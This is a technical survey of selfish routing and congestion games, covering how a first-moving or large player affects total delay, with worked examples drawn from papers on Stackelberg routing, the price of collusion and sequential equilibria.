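This also shows that the bound for small players depends heavily on linearity. The follower in that last example has only 2.4% of the traffic, yet the social cost nearly doubles. An exponent of 10,000 is extreme, but a queue near capacity also gets much slower with a little extra load, so a selfish first mover can do more harm on a nearly full server than on a half-empty one.

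### More players and other networks

Polpinit's work concentrates on two players, but the topping-up argument also applies when one player leads and several others then choose simultaneously. Bhaskar, Fleischer and Huang, in *The Price of Collusion in Series-Parallel Networks*, note that with linear latencies the delays in such an equilibrium are unique, so the leader can still recreate the simultaneous outcome. Both ceilings still apply to every player. With n players, they add up to 2ℓ and nC − (n − 1)ℓ, so the social cost is at most 2n/(n + 1) times the planner's. This ratio is 1.5 for three players and 1.82 for ten, and it stays below 2 for any number. These sums do not show how much of that extra cost a leader can actually cause.

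The argument fails with private links, because a player can't add flow to a link it has no access to. Polpinit's search found a rise of about 7% with private links, a ratio of 1.074. A threshold example gives a slightly larger rise. The shared link's latency equals its load, the leader has a flow of 1 and a private link of latency 2.4, and the follower has a flow of 0.986 and a private link of latency 2.8. When the leader commits first, the social cost rises from 3.569 to 3.851, a ratio of 1.079. So far, private links look only a little worse than shared ones, but there is no matching upper bound on the ratio.

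Even less carries over to leaders in networks where routes overlap. Bhaskar and colleagues prove bounds for series-parallel networks, which are built by joining links end to end or side by side, but their theorems assume that everyone chooses at once, with no leader. Under that assumption and with convex latencies, large players never produce a higher social cost than a crowd of small users would, and k players never exceed k times the planner's cost.

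*Stackelberg Routing in Atomic Network Games*, by Correa and Stier-Moses, studies a large leader in general networks, with small users as followers. In one example, the network has k parallel routes, each with one congestible link, and connections with no delay that allow a zigzag path through all k links. If everyone were a small user, the traffic would spread evenly and the delay would shrink as k grew. A leader that sends all its traffic along the zigzag loads every link, and everyone's delay stays at 1 or more. With enough routes, the ratio of the delay with the leader to the delay without it can be made arbitrarily large.

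A selfish leader would not do this, since its own traffic would queue at every link. The example therefore shows that commitment can make the extra cost arbitrarily large in such networks, but not that a selfish leader would ever choose such a commitment. Correa and Stier-Moses suspect that computing the leader's best selfish commitment is intractable in general, and they prove limits for two simple routing rules instead. Goldberg and Polpinit say that perhaps the main open question is whether, in the general case, the cost a selfish leader imposes on everyone can grow with the size of the network.

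## What if the other users are a crowd of small ones?

On parallel links that everyone can use, a selfish leader gains nothing by going first against a crowd of small users, and the total delay does not change. This no longer holds when some links are private, and a leader can then do more harm to a crowd than to one large rival. With a handful of medium-sized followers, the harm first grows as their number increases, then fades.

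### Why leading does not help on shared links

Suppose three parallel links are open to everyone. Links 1 and 2 each have a latency equal to their load, and link 3 always has latency 3. A company has 3 units of traffic, and a crowd of small users has 2 units in all. When everyone chooses at once, the company puts 1 unit on each link, and the small users put 1 unit on each of the first two. Links 1 and 2 then have latency 2, so no small user wants to move. The company doesn't want to move either, because shifting a little traffic from link 3 to link 1 would cut that traffic's delay from 3 to 2 per unit, but slowing the unit it already has on link 1 would add back 1 per unit moved.

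If the company commits first and shifts some traffic from link 2 to link 1, small users move the other way until the two latencies are equal again, at the same level as before. The company can therefore change the latencies only by changing the total traffic it puts on the two links. Extra traffic there raises the latency by only half as much as before, because the small users spread the increase over both links. But the increase now slows both of the company's units on those links instead of one. The cost per extra unit is 2 + 2 × 1/2, which is 3 again, so the company keeps its original split.

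These two effects cancel in general. Let L be the common latency of the links that the small users use, and F the leader's total flow on those links. When everyone chooses at once, the leader divides F so that its own flow times the slope is the same on each link, and this product equals F/Σ(1/slope), with the sum taken over those links. When the leader goes first, one more unit on those links raises L by 1/Σ(1/slope), which slows all F units. Either way, the leader's marginal cost is

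L + F/Σ(1/slope).

No other user responds to the leader on a link that only the leader uses, so the leader's marginal cost there is also the same in both games. The same loads therefore satisfy the leader's conditions whether or not it goes first.

If one large company controlled the 2 units in the example, the simultaneous outcome would be the same, with a social cost of 11. But a leader would then put all 3 of its units on the first two links, raising the social cost to 11.625, the same 5.7% increase as in the two-link example.

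The marginal-cost argument assumes that the small users stay on the same links and have enough traffic to offset the leader's moves. For linear latencies, a different argument works without these assumptions. Whatever the leader commits to, the small users end up on the links that are then fastest, so their total cost is no higher than if they had kept their simultaneous split at the new latencies. The leader bears the rest of the social cost, so its cost is at least what it would be if the small users had kept that split and the leader alone had produced the new loads. But the leader's simultaneous choice was already its lowest-cost reply to that split, even if replies with negative flow on some links are allowed. The leader therefore cannot lower its cost by moving first. Only the original latencies give it that lowest cost, so the social cost is also unchanged.

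Goldberg and Polpinit state this result only as a belief, and Polpinit's later thesis states it only as a suspicion. The nearest published proof is in Wan's (2015) *Strategic decentralization in binary choice composite congestion games*, which covers two shared links with convex, strictly increasing latencies. One theorem there shows that a leader does exactly as well as a player that divides its traffic optimally among independent agents. Another implies that a single large player among small users gains nothing by dividing its traffic. Together they show that such a player gains nothing by leading. Both theorems concern the player's own cost, not the social cost.

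### When the crowd does not move at all

In the two-link example, suppose that the follower's 2/3 of a unit belongs to small users. They all take link 1 and would leave it only if its latency rose above 2. The leader can raise the latency only to 5/3, even by putting its whole unit on link 1. Its best choice is therefore to put 2/3 there, as in the simultaneous game, and the social cost stays at 22/9. The small users' total delay is 0.889, compared with 1.083 when a single company manages the same traffic and moves some of it off link 1 in response to the leader.

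The crowd can even end up in the leader's position. Goldberg and Polpinit consider links with latencies x and x + 1, where the leader and the follower each have half a unit of traffic. Against one large follower, the leader puts all its traffic on the faster link and the follower puts 3/8 of a unit there. If the follower is replaced by a crowd of small users, they all take the faster link and the leader puts 3/8 of a unit there. In both cases, the side entirely on the faster link has a cost of 0.4375 and the other side has a cost of 0.469. Small users ignore the congestion they cause, so they stay on the faster link as if they had committed to it.

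A selfish leader may therefore prefer a large rival to a crowd. In Pigou's network, the company with 2/5 of the traffic has a total delay of 0.28 when it leads one large company, but 0.36 when it leads a crowd. Polpinit suggests that this preference holds in general, because a large follower reacts more to the leader. A crowd also makes a malicious leader easier to recognise. Against one large follower, selfish and malicious leaders both produce a social cost of 0.79. Against a crowd, a selfish leader produces 0.84, while a malicious one fills the fast link and produces 1.00.

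Correa and Stier-Moses point out that with a single origin and destination, small users never have more delay per unit of traffic than the leader, because they choose last and always take the fastest routes. In the Pigou case, their delay is 0.8 per unit and the leader's is 0.9.

### Private links make the crowd vulnerable

Catoni and Pallottino's network has two groups of traffic, each with 630 units, its own origin and destination, and a private link. The private links have latency f + 30 for the first group and f + 60 for the second, where f is the link's load. Both groups can also use a shared link with latency f. The table shows the outcome when the first group leads, for each way of organising the second.

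| | First group on shared link | Second group on shared link | First group's cost | Second group's cost | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone small | 210 | 240 | 283,500 | 283,500 | 567,000 |
| First large, second small, at once | 270 | 210 | 270,000 | 302,400 | 572,400 |
| First leads, second small | 315 | 187.5 | 266,963 | 316,575 | 583,538 |
| Both large, at once | 256 | 266 | 284,728 | 293,188 | 577,916 |
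| First leads, second large | 274.3 | 261.4 | 284,143 | 298,010 | 582,153 |

Goldberg and Polpinit print 576,404 and 580,032 for the last two rows and credit the first to Catoni and Pallottino. The table uses the slightly higher figures that follow from the stated latencies. The other social costs match the printed ones.

Leading a crowd raises the social cost by 1.9% here. The leader's cost falls by about 3,000, and the small users' cost rises by about 14,200. The small users' cost per unit is now 502.5, compared with about 424 for the leader. Theirs could not be higher if both groups had the same links to choose from.

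The equivalence fails here, as it does with proportional latencies, because the displaced traffic moves to a link the leader does not use. When everyone chooses at once, an extra unit on the shared link adds one unit of latency to each of the leader's 270 units there. If the leader commits first, the small users respond by moving half a unit to their private link, so the latency rises by only half as much.

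Moving first against one large company raises the social cost by only 0.7%. A large follower withdraws a quarter of a unit for each unit the leader adds, half as much as the crowd does. It withdraws less for the same reason as the follower in the two-link example, and also because traffic it moves to its private link slows its own traffic already there. The small users in the crowd ignore these effects, so they are easier to push off the shared link.

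Private links can also allow a leader to lower the social cost. Take the shared cable from the earlier example, where company A has 7 units of traffic and a private route with latency 10, but replace the other side with small users who have 5 units in total and a private route with latency 7. When everyone chooses at once, the small users keep the cable's latency at exactly 7. A puts 3 units on the cable and they put 4, for a social cost of 96. If A leads, each unit it adds displaces one of theirs and leaves the latency at 7, so A moves all its traffic to the cable and its cost falls from 61 to 49. The small users are no worse off, since their private route does not slow down as more of them use it and each still has a delay of 7. The social cost falls to 84, close to the planner's 80.

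### From one follower to many

On shared links, the price of selfish leadership approaches 1 as the number of followers grows, but it can rise first, even though Polpinit found it plausible that more followers would always lower it.

This example uses the same two links as the two-link example, with a leader that has 1 unit of traffic and m equal followers that choose simultaneously after it. Each follower has 2/(m + 2) units, exactly the amount it would put on link 1 if everyone chose at once. When the leader commits first, it puts its whole unit on link 1 for every m, and each follower cuts its traffic there to 1/(m + 1).

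| Followers | Latency of link 1, all at once | Latency of link 1, led | Social cost, all at once | Social cost, led | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.333 | 1.500 | 2.444 | 2.583 | 1.057 |
| 2 | 1.500 | 1.667 | 3.250 | 3.444 | 1.060 |
| 3 | 1.600 | 1.750 | 3.760 | 3.963 | 1.054 |
| 10 | 1.833 | 1.909 | 5.028 | 5.160 | 1.026 |
| 100 | 1.980 | 1.990 | 5.883 | 5.902 | 1.003 |

Together, m followers withdraw m/(m + 1) of whatever traffic the leader adds to link 1. This share grows with m, so with more followers the leader can add more traffic with less delay to itself. But more followers also compete more with each other, which brings link 1 closer to latency 2 before anyone leads and leaves less room for its latency to rise. With two followers, the leader raises the latency by 1/6, the same as with one, but the increase affects more traffic. With more than two, the shrinking room matters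 more.

The ratio rises at first partly because the followers' combined traffic grows with their number in this setup. If that total is fixed at 4/3 of a unit, the ratio still rises, from 1.037 with one follower to 1.050 with two or three, and then falls. But if the total is fixed at 2/3, as in the original example, splitting the follower into two equal companies removes the effect. Each has only 1/3 of a unit and prefers to keep all of it on link 1, even when the leader puts its whole unit there. So the number of followers is a poor guide to the harm unless one also knows whether they have traffic the leader can displace.

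The limit also requires that the small users choose separately, which many copies of one AI model might not do.

### Splitting up instead of going first

Wan's 2015 paper shows that a large player can also get the leader's advantage without moving first. The player divides its traffic among several agents, and each agent minimises only the delay of its own part.

In the two-link example, suppose the company with 1 unit gives half to each of two such agents. Three players now choose simultaneously, and each puts 1/2 on link 1. The company therefore has 1 unit there and its rival has 1/2, just as if the company had led. The company's cost falls from 1.556 to 1.5, and the social cost rises to 2.583. Against m followers in the setup above, the company needs m + 1 agents to match the leader's result.

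This works because each smaller agent ignores the delay it causes to the company's other traffic, so the two together put more traffic on the fast link than a single agent would. The rival then uses the fast link less, as it would if it faced a leader. Wan proves that, on two shared links, dividing one player never lowers the social cost or the cost of any other player. Wan also notes that the others cannot detect the division, since they see only the traffic on each link. A company that runs several AI agents, each judged on its own delays, could therefore raise the total delay as a leader can, but without announcing anything.

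### The price of collusion

A crowd of small users can produce more total delay than two large companies. If all 5/3 units in the two-link example belong to small users, they all take link 1, and the social cost is 25/9, or 2.778. With two large companies, the social cost is 7% lower, even when one of them leads.

Hayrapetyan, Tardos and Wexler introduced the price of collusion to measure how social cost changes when small users form coalitions that each act as one large player. It is the worst-case ratio of the social cost after the coalitions form to the social cost before, with everyone choosing simultaneously in both cases. They showed that this ratio never exceeds 1 on shared parallel links, and the same holds on series-parallel networks with convex latencies.

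To prove the series-parallel result for linear latencies, Bhaskar and colleagues start with players of equal size, for which the bound was already known. They then gradually shift traffic from smaller players to larger ones until each has its actual share, and show that the total delay never rises. Finally, they show that other convex latencies cannot give a worse ratio than linear ones. A bound on the price of collusion also extends guarantees about crowds to coalitions. If a crowd's total delay is at most α times the optimum, and the coalitions' total delay is at most β times the crowd's, then the coalitions' total delay is at most αβ times the optimum. On shared parallel links with linear latencies, this means that large players choosing at once have a total delay of at most 4/3 times the optimum.

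Wan (2012) proved in *Coalitions in nonatomic network congestion games* that, on parallel links with convex, strictly increasing latencies, everyone benefits from the coalitions. Users who stay outside benefit most, and members of larger coalitions have a higher average latency than members of smaller ones. Pigou's network shows the same pattern, although its slow link has a constant latency. If a fraction T of the traffic forms one coalition, it sends half of its traffic on the slow link. The fast link's latency falls from 1 to 1 − T/2, so each outsider saves T/2, while the coalition's members save only T/4 on average. The social cost is 1 − T/2 + T²/4, which falls as the coalition grows and reaches the planner's 0.75 when it includes everyone.

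This makes such a coalition hard to form, since each small user would rather let others join. It also explains why a company might divide its traffic among independent agents, which partly breaks up its own coalition and leaves its rival to use more of the slow link.

With several origins and destinations, the price of collusion can exceed 1 even when latencies are linear. In Catoni and Pallottino's network, turning the first group into one large player raises the social cost by 1.0%, and turning both groups into large players raises it by 1.9%. If the first group is a large player that also leads, and the second is still a crowd, the social cost is 2.9% higher than if everyone were small. Wan's 2015 paper cites another example, from Cominetti and colleagues, in which two groups have private routes of fixed latency and share one congestible road. Turning one group into a single large player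 raises the social cost from 3.8 to 3.89.

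## What if each agent must pick a single route?

When each agent has one indivisible job and all jobs are the same size, going first on shared parallel links usually affects only who gets the faster link, not the total delay. A first mover can raise the total when some links are private or when routes overlap. If many agents choose in turn and each anticipates all the later choices, the total can exceed what a central planner would achieve by any factor.

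### The unsplittable game

The large players discussed so far could split their traffic, but a vehicle takes one road and a job often runs on one server. In the unsplittable game, each player sends one unit of traffic along one route, and a link's latency depends on how many players use it.

With linear latencies, the social cost at a Nash equilibrium is at most 5/2 times the planner's, compared with 4/3 for small users. Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein proved the 5/2 bound in 2005, as did Christodoulou and Koutsoupias independently.

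A game with three agents, A, B and C, reaches the bound. Each agent has a left link and a right link, and each link's latency equals its number of users. An agent can use its own two links, or it can use the left links of both other agents and the right link of the next agent (B for A, C for B, A for C). If all three use their own links, each has a delay of 2 and the social cost is 6. If all three use the three-link route, every left link carries two agents and every right link carries one, so each agent's delay is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 and the social cost is 15. An agent that switched back alone would share its left link with two others and its right link with one, for a delay of 3 + 2 = 5, so none has a reason to switch.

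The ratio can't be higher, because at equilibrium no player gains by moving to the route the planner would give it. If each link's latency equals its number of users, and a link has x players at equilibrium and y in the planner's solution, then each of those y players would face a latency of at most x + 1 there by moving alone. The equilibrium cost is therefore at most the sum of y(x + 1) over all links. For whole numbers, y(x + 1) never exceeds (5/3)y² + (1/3)x². The equilibrium cost is thus at most 5/3 of the planner's cost plus 1/3 of itself, so it is at most 5/2 times the planner's cost. The same steps work for any latency ax + b.

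The 1 in x + 1 is the player's own job. It matters less as jobs get smaller, so the price of anarchy falls towards its small-user value.

The three agents in the example are exactly indifferent between their two options. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026) prove in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* that this is true of every game that reaches the worst ratio. They infer that such equilibria are probably rare, and that agents who randomise among equally good routes may avoid them. In the example, one agent's switch can undo the equilibrium. If A returns to its own links, its delay stays at 5, but B can then cut its delay from 5 to 3 by doing the same. C can then cut its delay from 6 to 2 by returning too, which leaves all three with a delay of 2.

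### Choosing in turn

Jobs often arrive one after another. Paes Leme, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2012), in *The Curse of Simultaneity*, proposed studying games in which players choose in a fixed order, see all earlier choices and anticipate all later ones. The outcome is a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan is its best response in every position the game could reach, even those that never arise. One can find such an equilibrium by working backwards from the last player.

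The sequential price of anarchy is the highest ratio of the social cost to the planner's cost over all orders and all such equilibria. Like the price of anarchy, it does not isolate the effect of going first.

Choosing in turn can rule out equilibria in which everyone is stuck with the same bad choice. In an example similar to one from Paes Leme and colleagues, ten players choose between a machine that costs 1.1 and one that costs 10, and the users of a machine share its cost equally. If all ten use the expensive machine, each pays 1, and nobody switches alone because that would cost 1.1. When they choose in turn, the first can take the cheap machine and rely on the others to follow. But on a congested link, sharing raises a player's cost instead of lowering it, so later players tend to avoid the links that earlier players chose, and an early player can exploit this.

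### Equal jobs on shared links

When all players can use every parallel link and no player is ever exactly indifferent between two links, the first player cannot change the total cost by moving first. Groenland and Schäfer (2018) prove in *The Curse of Ties in Congestion Games with Limited Lookahead* that, under these conditions, choosing in turn produces the same loads as choosing at once. With full foresight, the first player gets the lowest delay. A leader with divisible traffic raises the total by putting extra traffic on the fast link, but a leader with one job can't do this because it can take only one place there.

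Suppose three agents take turns sending one job each to one of two servers, whose delays with x jobs are x and x + 0.5. If the first agent is short-sighted, it picks the first server, the second agent picks the other, and the third joins the first agent, whose delay rises to 2. If the first agent foresees this, it picks the second server and has a delay of 1.5, while the other two share the first server. The total delay is 5.5 in both cases.

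More foresight does not always help the first job. With five jobs on these servers, a first job that anticipates the next two choices takes the second server and has a delay of 2.5. If it anticipates the next three, it takes the first server and has a delay of 3. If it anticipates all four, its delay is 2.5 again.

### Private links

As with divisible traffic, private links can make going first harmful. De Jong and Uetz (2019) give an example in *The sequential price of anarchy for affine congestion games with few players*, with two players, one shared link and a private link for each player. In a version without ties, the delay is 0.9 times the number of users on the shared link, 1 on the first player's private link and 1.7 on the second player's. The planner gives the shared link to the second player, for a total delay of 1.9. If the first player chooses first, however, it takes the shared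 link. The second player then uses its private link, because joining the shared one would mean a delay of 1.8. The first player cuts its own delay by 0.1 but adds 0.8 to the second player's, which raises the total to 2.6.

If the second player chooses first instead, the total is 1.9. Both outcomes are equilibria when the players choose at the same time, so whether the first mover has done harm depends on which equilibrium the players would otherwise have reached.

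Examples of this kind come arbitrarily close to a ratio of 1.5, which de Jong and Uetz prove is the worst possible for two equal players who choose in turn. *Exact Price of Anarchy for Weighted Congestion Games with Two Players* (2022) extends this to players of different sizes. In one version, which counts each player's delay once regardless of the player's size, the worst ratio is 1.75 if the first player is three times as large as the second, and 1.6 if the sizes are swapped.

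### A detour that pays

Where routes overlap, a first mover may choose a slower route than it needs to, to influence how others respond. The following example comes from *The Inefficiency of Nash and Subgame Perfect Equilibria for Network Routing* (Correa, de Jong and colleagues, 2019), with the numbers slightly adjusted to avoid ties.

Two agents each send one job from the same origin to the same destination. Each link's latency is proportional to the number of jobs on it, and the latencies given here are for one job. A direct link has latency 4. A job can also go through a midpoint, which it reaches by a fast link (1) or a slow one (2.1). From there, the upper route uses link U (1) and then a short link (0.1), while the lower route uses another short link (0.1) and then link V (1). A zero-latency connection from the end of U to the start of V lets a job use both U and V and skip the short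 links.

| | First agent's route | Second agent's route | First agent's delay | Second agent's delay | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent takes the obvious route | Fast link, U | Fast link, V | 3.1 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| First agent takes the detour | Fast link, U and V | Direct link | 3.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Planner | Fast link, U | Slow link, V | 2.1 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

The first agent's delay on the obvious route would be 2.1 if it had the fast link to itself. But the second agent's best reply is to share the fast link and continue over V, which raises the first agent's delay to 3.1. If the first agent uses both U and V, the second agent has to share a link whichever way it continues from the midpoint. Its best delay through the midpoint is then 4.1, so it takes the direct link, and the first agent's delay is 3.

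The first row is also the outcome when the agents choose simultaneously, so commitment raises the social cost by 13%. The first agent gains 0.1 and the second loses 0.9. Once the second agent has taken the direct link, the first could reduce its delay to 2.1 by dropping V, so the detour works only if the first agent can't change its route. The detour also requires foresight, because a first agent that looked only at current delays would take the obvious route.

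### More players

With two players, the worst case is still better when they choose in turn than when they choose at the same time. With more players, this advantage shrinks and then reverses.

| | Worst ratio, all at once | Worst ratio, in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Two players | 2 | 1.5 |
| Three players | 2.5 | 2.13 |
| Four players | 2.5 | above 2.55 |
| Two players, same origin and destination | 1.6 | 1.4 |
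| Any number, same origin and destination | below 2.5 | no limit |

De Jong and Uetz found the three-player figure by showing that a worst case needs at most 4,095 resources and then computing it with a linear program. Correa and colleagues later proved that the sequential ratio grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of players, even when all players have the same origin and destination. This disproved De Jong and Uetz's conjecture that the ratio would stay below 5/2 for any number of players.

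Their proof relies on threats that an agent can carry out without any loss to itself. Groenland and Schäfer give a small example. Two travellers can take the metro, which takes 6 minutes, or a single bike, which takes 3 minutes for one rider and 5 for two. After the bike ride there is a short walk of 1 minute or a long one of 2. Once the first traveller has taken the bike, the second needs 6 minutes whether it takes the metro or shares the bike and walks the short way. Suppose it will take the metro only if the first traveller walks the long way. The first traveller then does best to walk the long way, which makes its whole trip 5 minutes. If it walked the short way, the second traveller would share the bike and the first traveller's trip would take 6.

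Correa and colleagues extend this to a long sequence of players. Their network is a chain of x segments, each with many parallel links. Each link has a latency of 1/x per user, and free connections let a player use several links in the same segment. The planner would give each player one link per segment, and nearly everyone would have a delay of 1. In the bad equilibrium, nearly every player uses √x links in each segment, and groups of √x players use the same ones. With x = 100, such a player uses ten links in each of the 100 segments and shares each link with nine others, so their delay is 100 instead of 1.

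A player that tried a shorter route would gain nothing, because later players would crowd onto its links until its delay was at least x. Each of those later players would add its job to one of the offender's links and use empty links in the other segments, for a delay just under 2. A later player that refused to punish the offender this way would have a delay of at least 2, because the players after it would crowd onto its own links, so each does better by punishing.

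Correa and colleagues concede that a ratio that grows without limit may seem unrealistic in practice. Unlike the two-agent detour, their result depends on how players break ties, and the same network also has a sequential equilibrium that achieves the planner's cost. They leave open whether the ratio can still grow without limit when the equilibrium is unique.

### One leader instead of a queue

Almost every player in these games both leads and follows, whereas in a single-leader game one player commits first and the rest then choose simultaneously. The two games are identical with two players, but with more players a single leader can raise the social cost far less. If everyone has the same origin and destination and latencies are linear, the social cost with one selfish leader is at most four times the planner's, however many followers there are.

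To see why, suppose there are n players and the leader takes the route that is fastest for a player alone. Even if everyone else joins the leader, the route's delay is at most n times what it would be for one player. Each player in the planner's solution has at least that one-player delay, so the planner's total is at least n times as large, and the leader's cost is at most the planner's total. The followers are in equilibrium given the leader's route, so the inequality from the 5/2 proof limits their combined cost to at most 5/3 of the planner's total plus 1/3 of the actual total. Adding the leader's cost gives at most 8/3 of the planner's total plus 1/3 of the actual total, so the actual total is at most four times the planner's.

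### How much foresight this takes

These sequential results assume that each player knows who will choose later, which routes those players can use and what they want. Paes Leme and colleagues accept that this assumption may be too strong in many applications.

Even with that knowledge, finding the best choice can be very hard. Correa and colleagues prove that computing the sequential outcome is NP-hard even for two players with the same origin and destination, so no known method is fast on all large networks, though a simultaneous equilibrium of the same game is easy to compute. Chen and Xu (2020) reproduce an example with five jobs and two machines in which the foresighted first job chooses a machine that takes almost 3 units of time to process it, although the other would take almost none. If ties are broken in the way that supports this choice, later jobs would crowd the other machine,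 and the first job would wait about 3 units there too.

Agents with less foresight can have a better guarantee. Groenland and Schäfer show that the social cost is at most 4/3 of the planner's if agents with the same origin and destination arrive in turn on a series-parallel network with linear latencies, and each takes the fastest route at that moment.

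## How much can a first mover help if it wants the total to fall?

On parallel links, a benevolent leader that controls a share α of the traffic can keep the social cost to at most 1/α times the planner's when small users control the rest. This holds even with latencies for which small users alone could exceed the planner's cost by any factor. In networks where routes overlap, no strategy can guarantee this bound. The leader's own traffic is also delayed more, because it has to use the slow links that others avoid. These guarantees therefore don't cover an agent that minimises its own delay.

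### Two ways to use the first move

Most Stackelberg routing theory assumes a benevolent leader and many followers. *Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks* (Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer, 2010) gives the example of an internet provider that centrally routes part of the traffic crossing its network. Both standard strategies start by working out how a planner would route all the traffic, including the followers'.

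Under Largest Latency First (LLF), the leader ranks the links by their latency in the planner's solution. It fills the slowest link up to the planner's load, then the next slowest, until it has no traffic left. Small users choose the fast links on their own, so the leader's traffic is most useful on the links they would underuse.

Under Scale, the leader sends α times the planner's load on every link. Its traffic is then a miniature copy of the planner's solution.

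In Pigou's network, the planner puts half the traffic on each link, for a social cost of 0.75. Suppose the leader has 0.4 of the traffic. Under LLF, it puts all 0.4 on the slow link. The small users put their 0.6 on the fast link, and the social cost is 0.4 + 0.6² = 0.76. Under Scale, the leader puts 0.2 on each link and the small users again take the fast one, which now carries 0.8. The social cost is 0.2 + 0.8² = 0.84.

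Scale does worse because it sends half of the leader's traffic to a link that the crowd already overuses. In this network, a selfish company of any size also splits its traffic in half, so Scale lowers the total cost no more than self-interest would. Scale reaches the optimum only when the leader has all the traffic, while LLF reaches it once the leader has half.

### What the leader can guarantee on parallel links

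Roughgarden proved that on parallel links LLF keeps the social cost to at most 1/α times the planner's for any latency functions, and at most 4/(3 + α) times for linear ones. With α = 0.4, these limits are 2.5 and about 1.18.

The first guarantee matters most when latencies are steep. In Pigou's network with latency x¹⁰⁰ on the fast link, a leader with just over 4.5% of the traffic can put it all on the slow link and reduce the social cost from 1 to the planner's minimum of 0.055.

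Swamy gives a short proof of the 1/α limit. Let the total traffic be 1 and let C be the planner's cost. Let λ be the latency, in the planner's solution, of the last link the leader reaches under LLF.

- All of the leader's traffic goes on links that have latency λ or more in the planner's solution. The planner also has at least that much traffic on them, so C is at least αλ.
- The small users' latency cannot exceed λ. If it did, every link would be slower than λ. The last link the leader reached, and all the links it did not reach, would then carry more than the planner's load. The leader has already filled the other links to the planner's load, so the loads would add up to more than 1.
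- The small users' total cost is therefore at most (1 − α)λ, which is at most (1 − α)C/α. The leader's links are no slower than in the planner's solution, so its own cost is at most C. The two costs add up to at most C/α.

Neither limit can be improved. Suppose the slow link has latency 1, the fast link has latency x/0.6, and the leader again has 0.4 of the traffic. The small users have just enough traffic to raise the fast link's latency to 1 by themselves, so everyone's delay is 1 whatever the leader does. A planner would put only 0.3 of the traffic on the fast link, for a social cost of 0.85. The ratio of the two costs is 1/0.85, which equals 4/(3 + α). If the fast link's latency is (x/0.6)^p instead, the planner's cost falls towards 0.4 as p grows, and the ratio approaches 2.5.

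For latencies between these extremes, Swamy proves that the ratio is at most α + (1 − α)ρ, where ρ is the price of anarchy for that class without a leader. The leader's traffic costs no more than it would in the planner's solution, and the rest costs at most ρ times as much as it would there. With cubic latencies, ρ is about 1.90, so a leader with 40% of the traffic lowers the worst ratio to at most 1.54.

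### How much traffic the leader needs

A leader with too little traffic may be unable to lower the social cost. Suppose three links have latencies x, x + 1 and x + 2, and there are 6 units of traffic. Small users put 3, 2 and 1 units on them, so every link has latency 3 and the social cost is 18. The planner would put 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units on them, which lowers the social cost to 17.5.

The planner changes the loads only by moving half a unit from the first link to the third. But if the leader puts up to 1 unit on the third link, the small users move the same amount of traffic off it and the loads stay the same. A leader changes the outcome only if it puts more traffic on some link than the small users would have put there without a leader.

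| Leader's share of traffic | Social cost under LLF | Social cost under Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 17% | 18 | 18 |
| 25% | 17.625 | 18 |
| 50% | 17.625 | 18 |
| 58.3% | 17.5 | 18 |
| 80% | 17.5 | 17.76 |
| 100% | 17.5 | 17.5 |

A leader with a quarter of the traffic can use LLF to achieve three-quarters of the possible saving. Controlling more traffic doesn't increase the saving until the leader has over 54%, because the extra traffic goes on the second link, where it only replaces small users' traffic. The Scale strategy doesn't change the total until the leader has two-thirds of the traffic.

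Sharma and Williamson studied the lower threshold, the share of traffic below which control doesn't reduce the total cost, for parallel links with linear latencies. Kaporis and Spirakis showed how to efficiently compute the smallest share that restores the optimum. On parallel links, small users stay only on the fastest links, so the leader has to supply all the traffic that the planner puts on slower ones. Here the leader needs 3.5 of the 6 units, or 58.3%, to remove an excess cost of less than 3%. In Pigou's network it needs half the traffic, and in the steep version about 4.5%.

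Between the two thresholds, finding the leader's best strategy can be hard. Roughgarden proved that this is NP-hard even for parallel links with linear latencies. This is partly because the leader must choose which links to take over from the crowd, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of links. Finding a strategy that is close to the best is much easier. *Improved Results for Stackelberg Scheduling Strategies* (Kumar and Marathe, 2001) gives a method for parallel links that gets within any chosen percentage of the best strategy's cost, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

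### Why the guarantee fails when routes overlap

Roughgarden asked whether a leader with a given share of the traffic could keep the social cost within a fixed multiple of the planner's on every network. Bonifaci and colleagues proved that no share below 100% is enough to guarantee this.

Their network resembles a long road with k bridges in a row. Long-distance traffic has to cross every bridge. Each bridge also has a group of local users, who can either cross it or take their own road, which always has latency 1. A bridge has no delay when only the long-distance traffic uses it, but its latency rises to 1 if the whole local group joins. The bridge is therefore never slower than the local road, so small local users take it. A planner would keep them all on their own roads so that the long-distance traffic had no delay.

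Suppose the leader has 0.4 of the traffic. The network is then built with 0.7 of the traffic in local groups and 0.3 travelling long distance. Even if the leader uses all its traffic to keep local users off the bridges, 3/7 of the local traffic still crosses them. With k bridges, the latencies add up to about 3k/7, whether the leader controls part of every group or all of some groups. With 100 bridges, each long-distance user has a delay of about 43, which adds nearly 12.9 to the social cost. The planner's total cost is at most 0.7, so the ratio of the two costs is above 18, and it grows in proportion to the number of bridges.

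On parallel links, a user who takes a congested link delays only the others on that link. In this example, the long-distance users can be delayed by every local group, and the leader does not have enough traffic to protect them at every bridge. The example also needs latencies that rise steeply with traffic, because each local group gets smaller as the number of bridges grows but must still raise its bridge's latency from 0 to 1. With linear latencies, the usual limit of 4/3 applies.

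Bonifaci and colleagues extend the result to networks with one origin and one destination by adding links that become extremely slow above a certain load. In these networks, even the leader's own cost can exceed the planner's total by any factor, whatever the leader does. Because the comparison is with the planner, it doesn't show that a selfish leader produces a worse outcome than simultaneous choice would.

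Concern for others helps more reliably when everyone has a little of it. Bonifaci and colleagues cite a model by Chen and Kempe in which users care partly about their own delay and partly about the average delay. If every user gives the average the same positive weight β, the total cost in any network is at most 1/β times what a planner could achieve, for a broad class of latency functions. But if any fixed fraction of the traffic is entirely selfish, the bridge network shows that no such bound holds in general, however altruistic the rest are.

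### What a leader can still promise in general networks

Some guarantees still hold if the network has a simple shape. Swamy proves that on series-parallel networks, LLF keeps the social cost within 1 + 1/α times the planner's for any latencies. For any network with one origin and one destination, Bonifaci and colleagues prove that LLF keeps the social cost within (n − 1)(m + 1/α) times the planner's, where n is the number of junctions and m the number of links. This bound is far too large to be a useful forecast, but it shows that the ratio between the two costs can grow without limit only if the network grows too.

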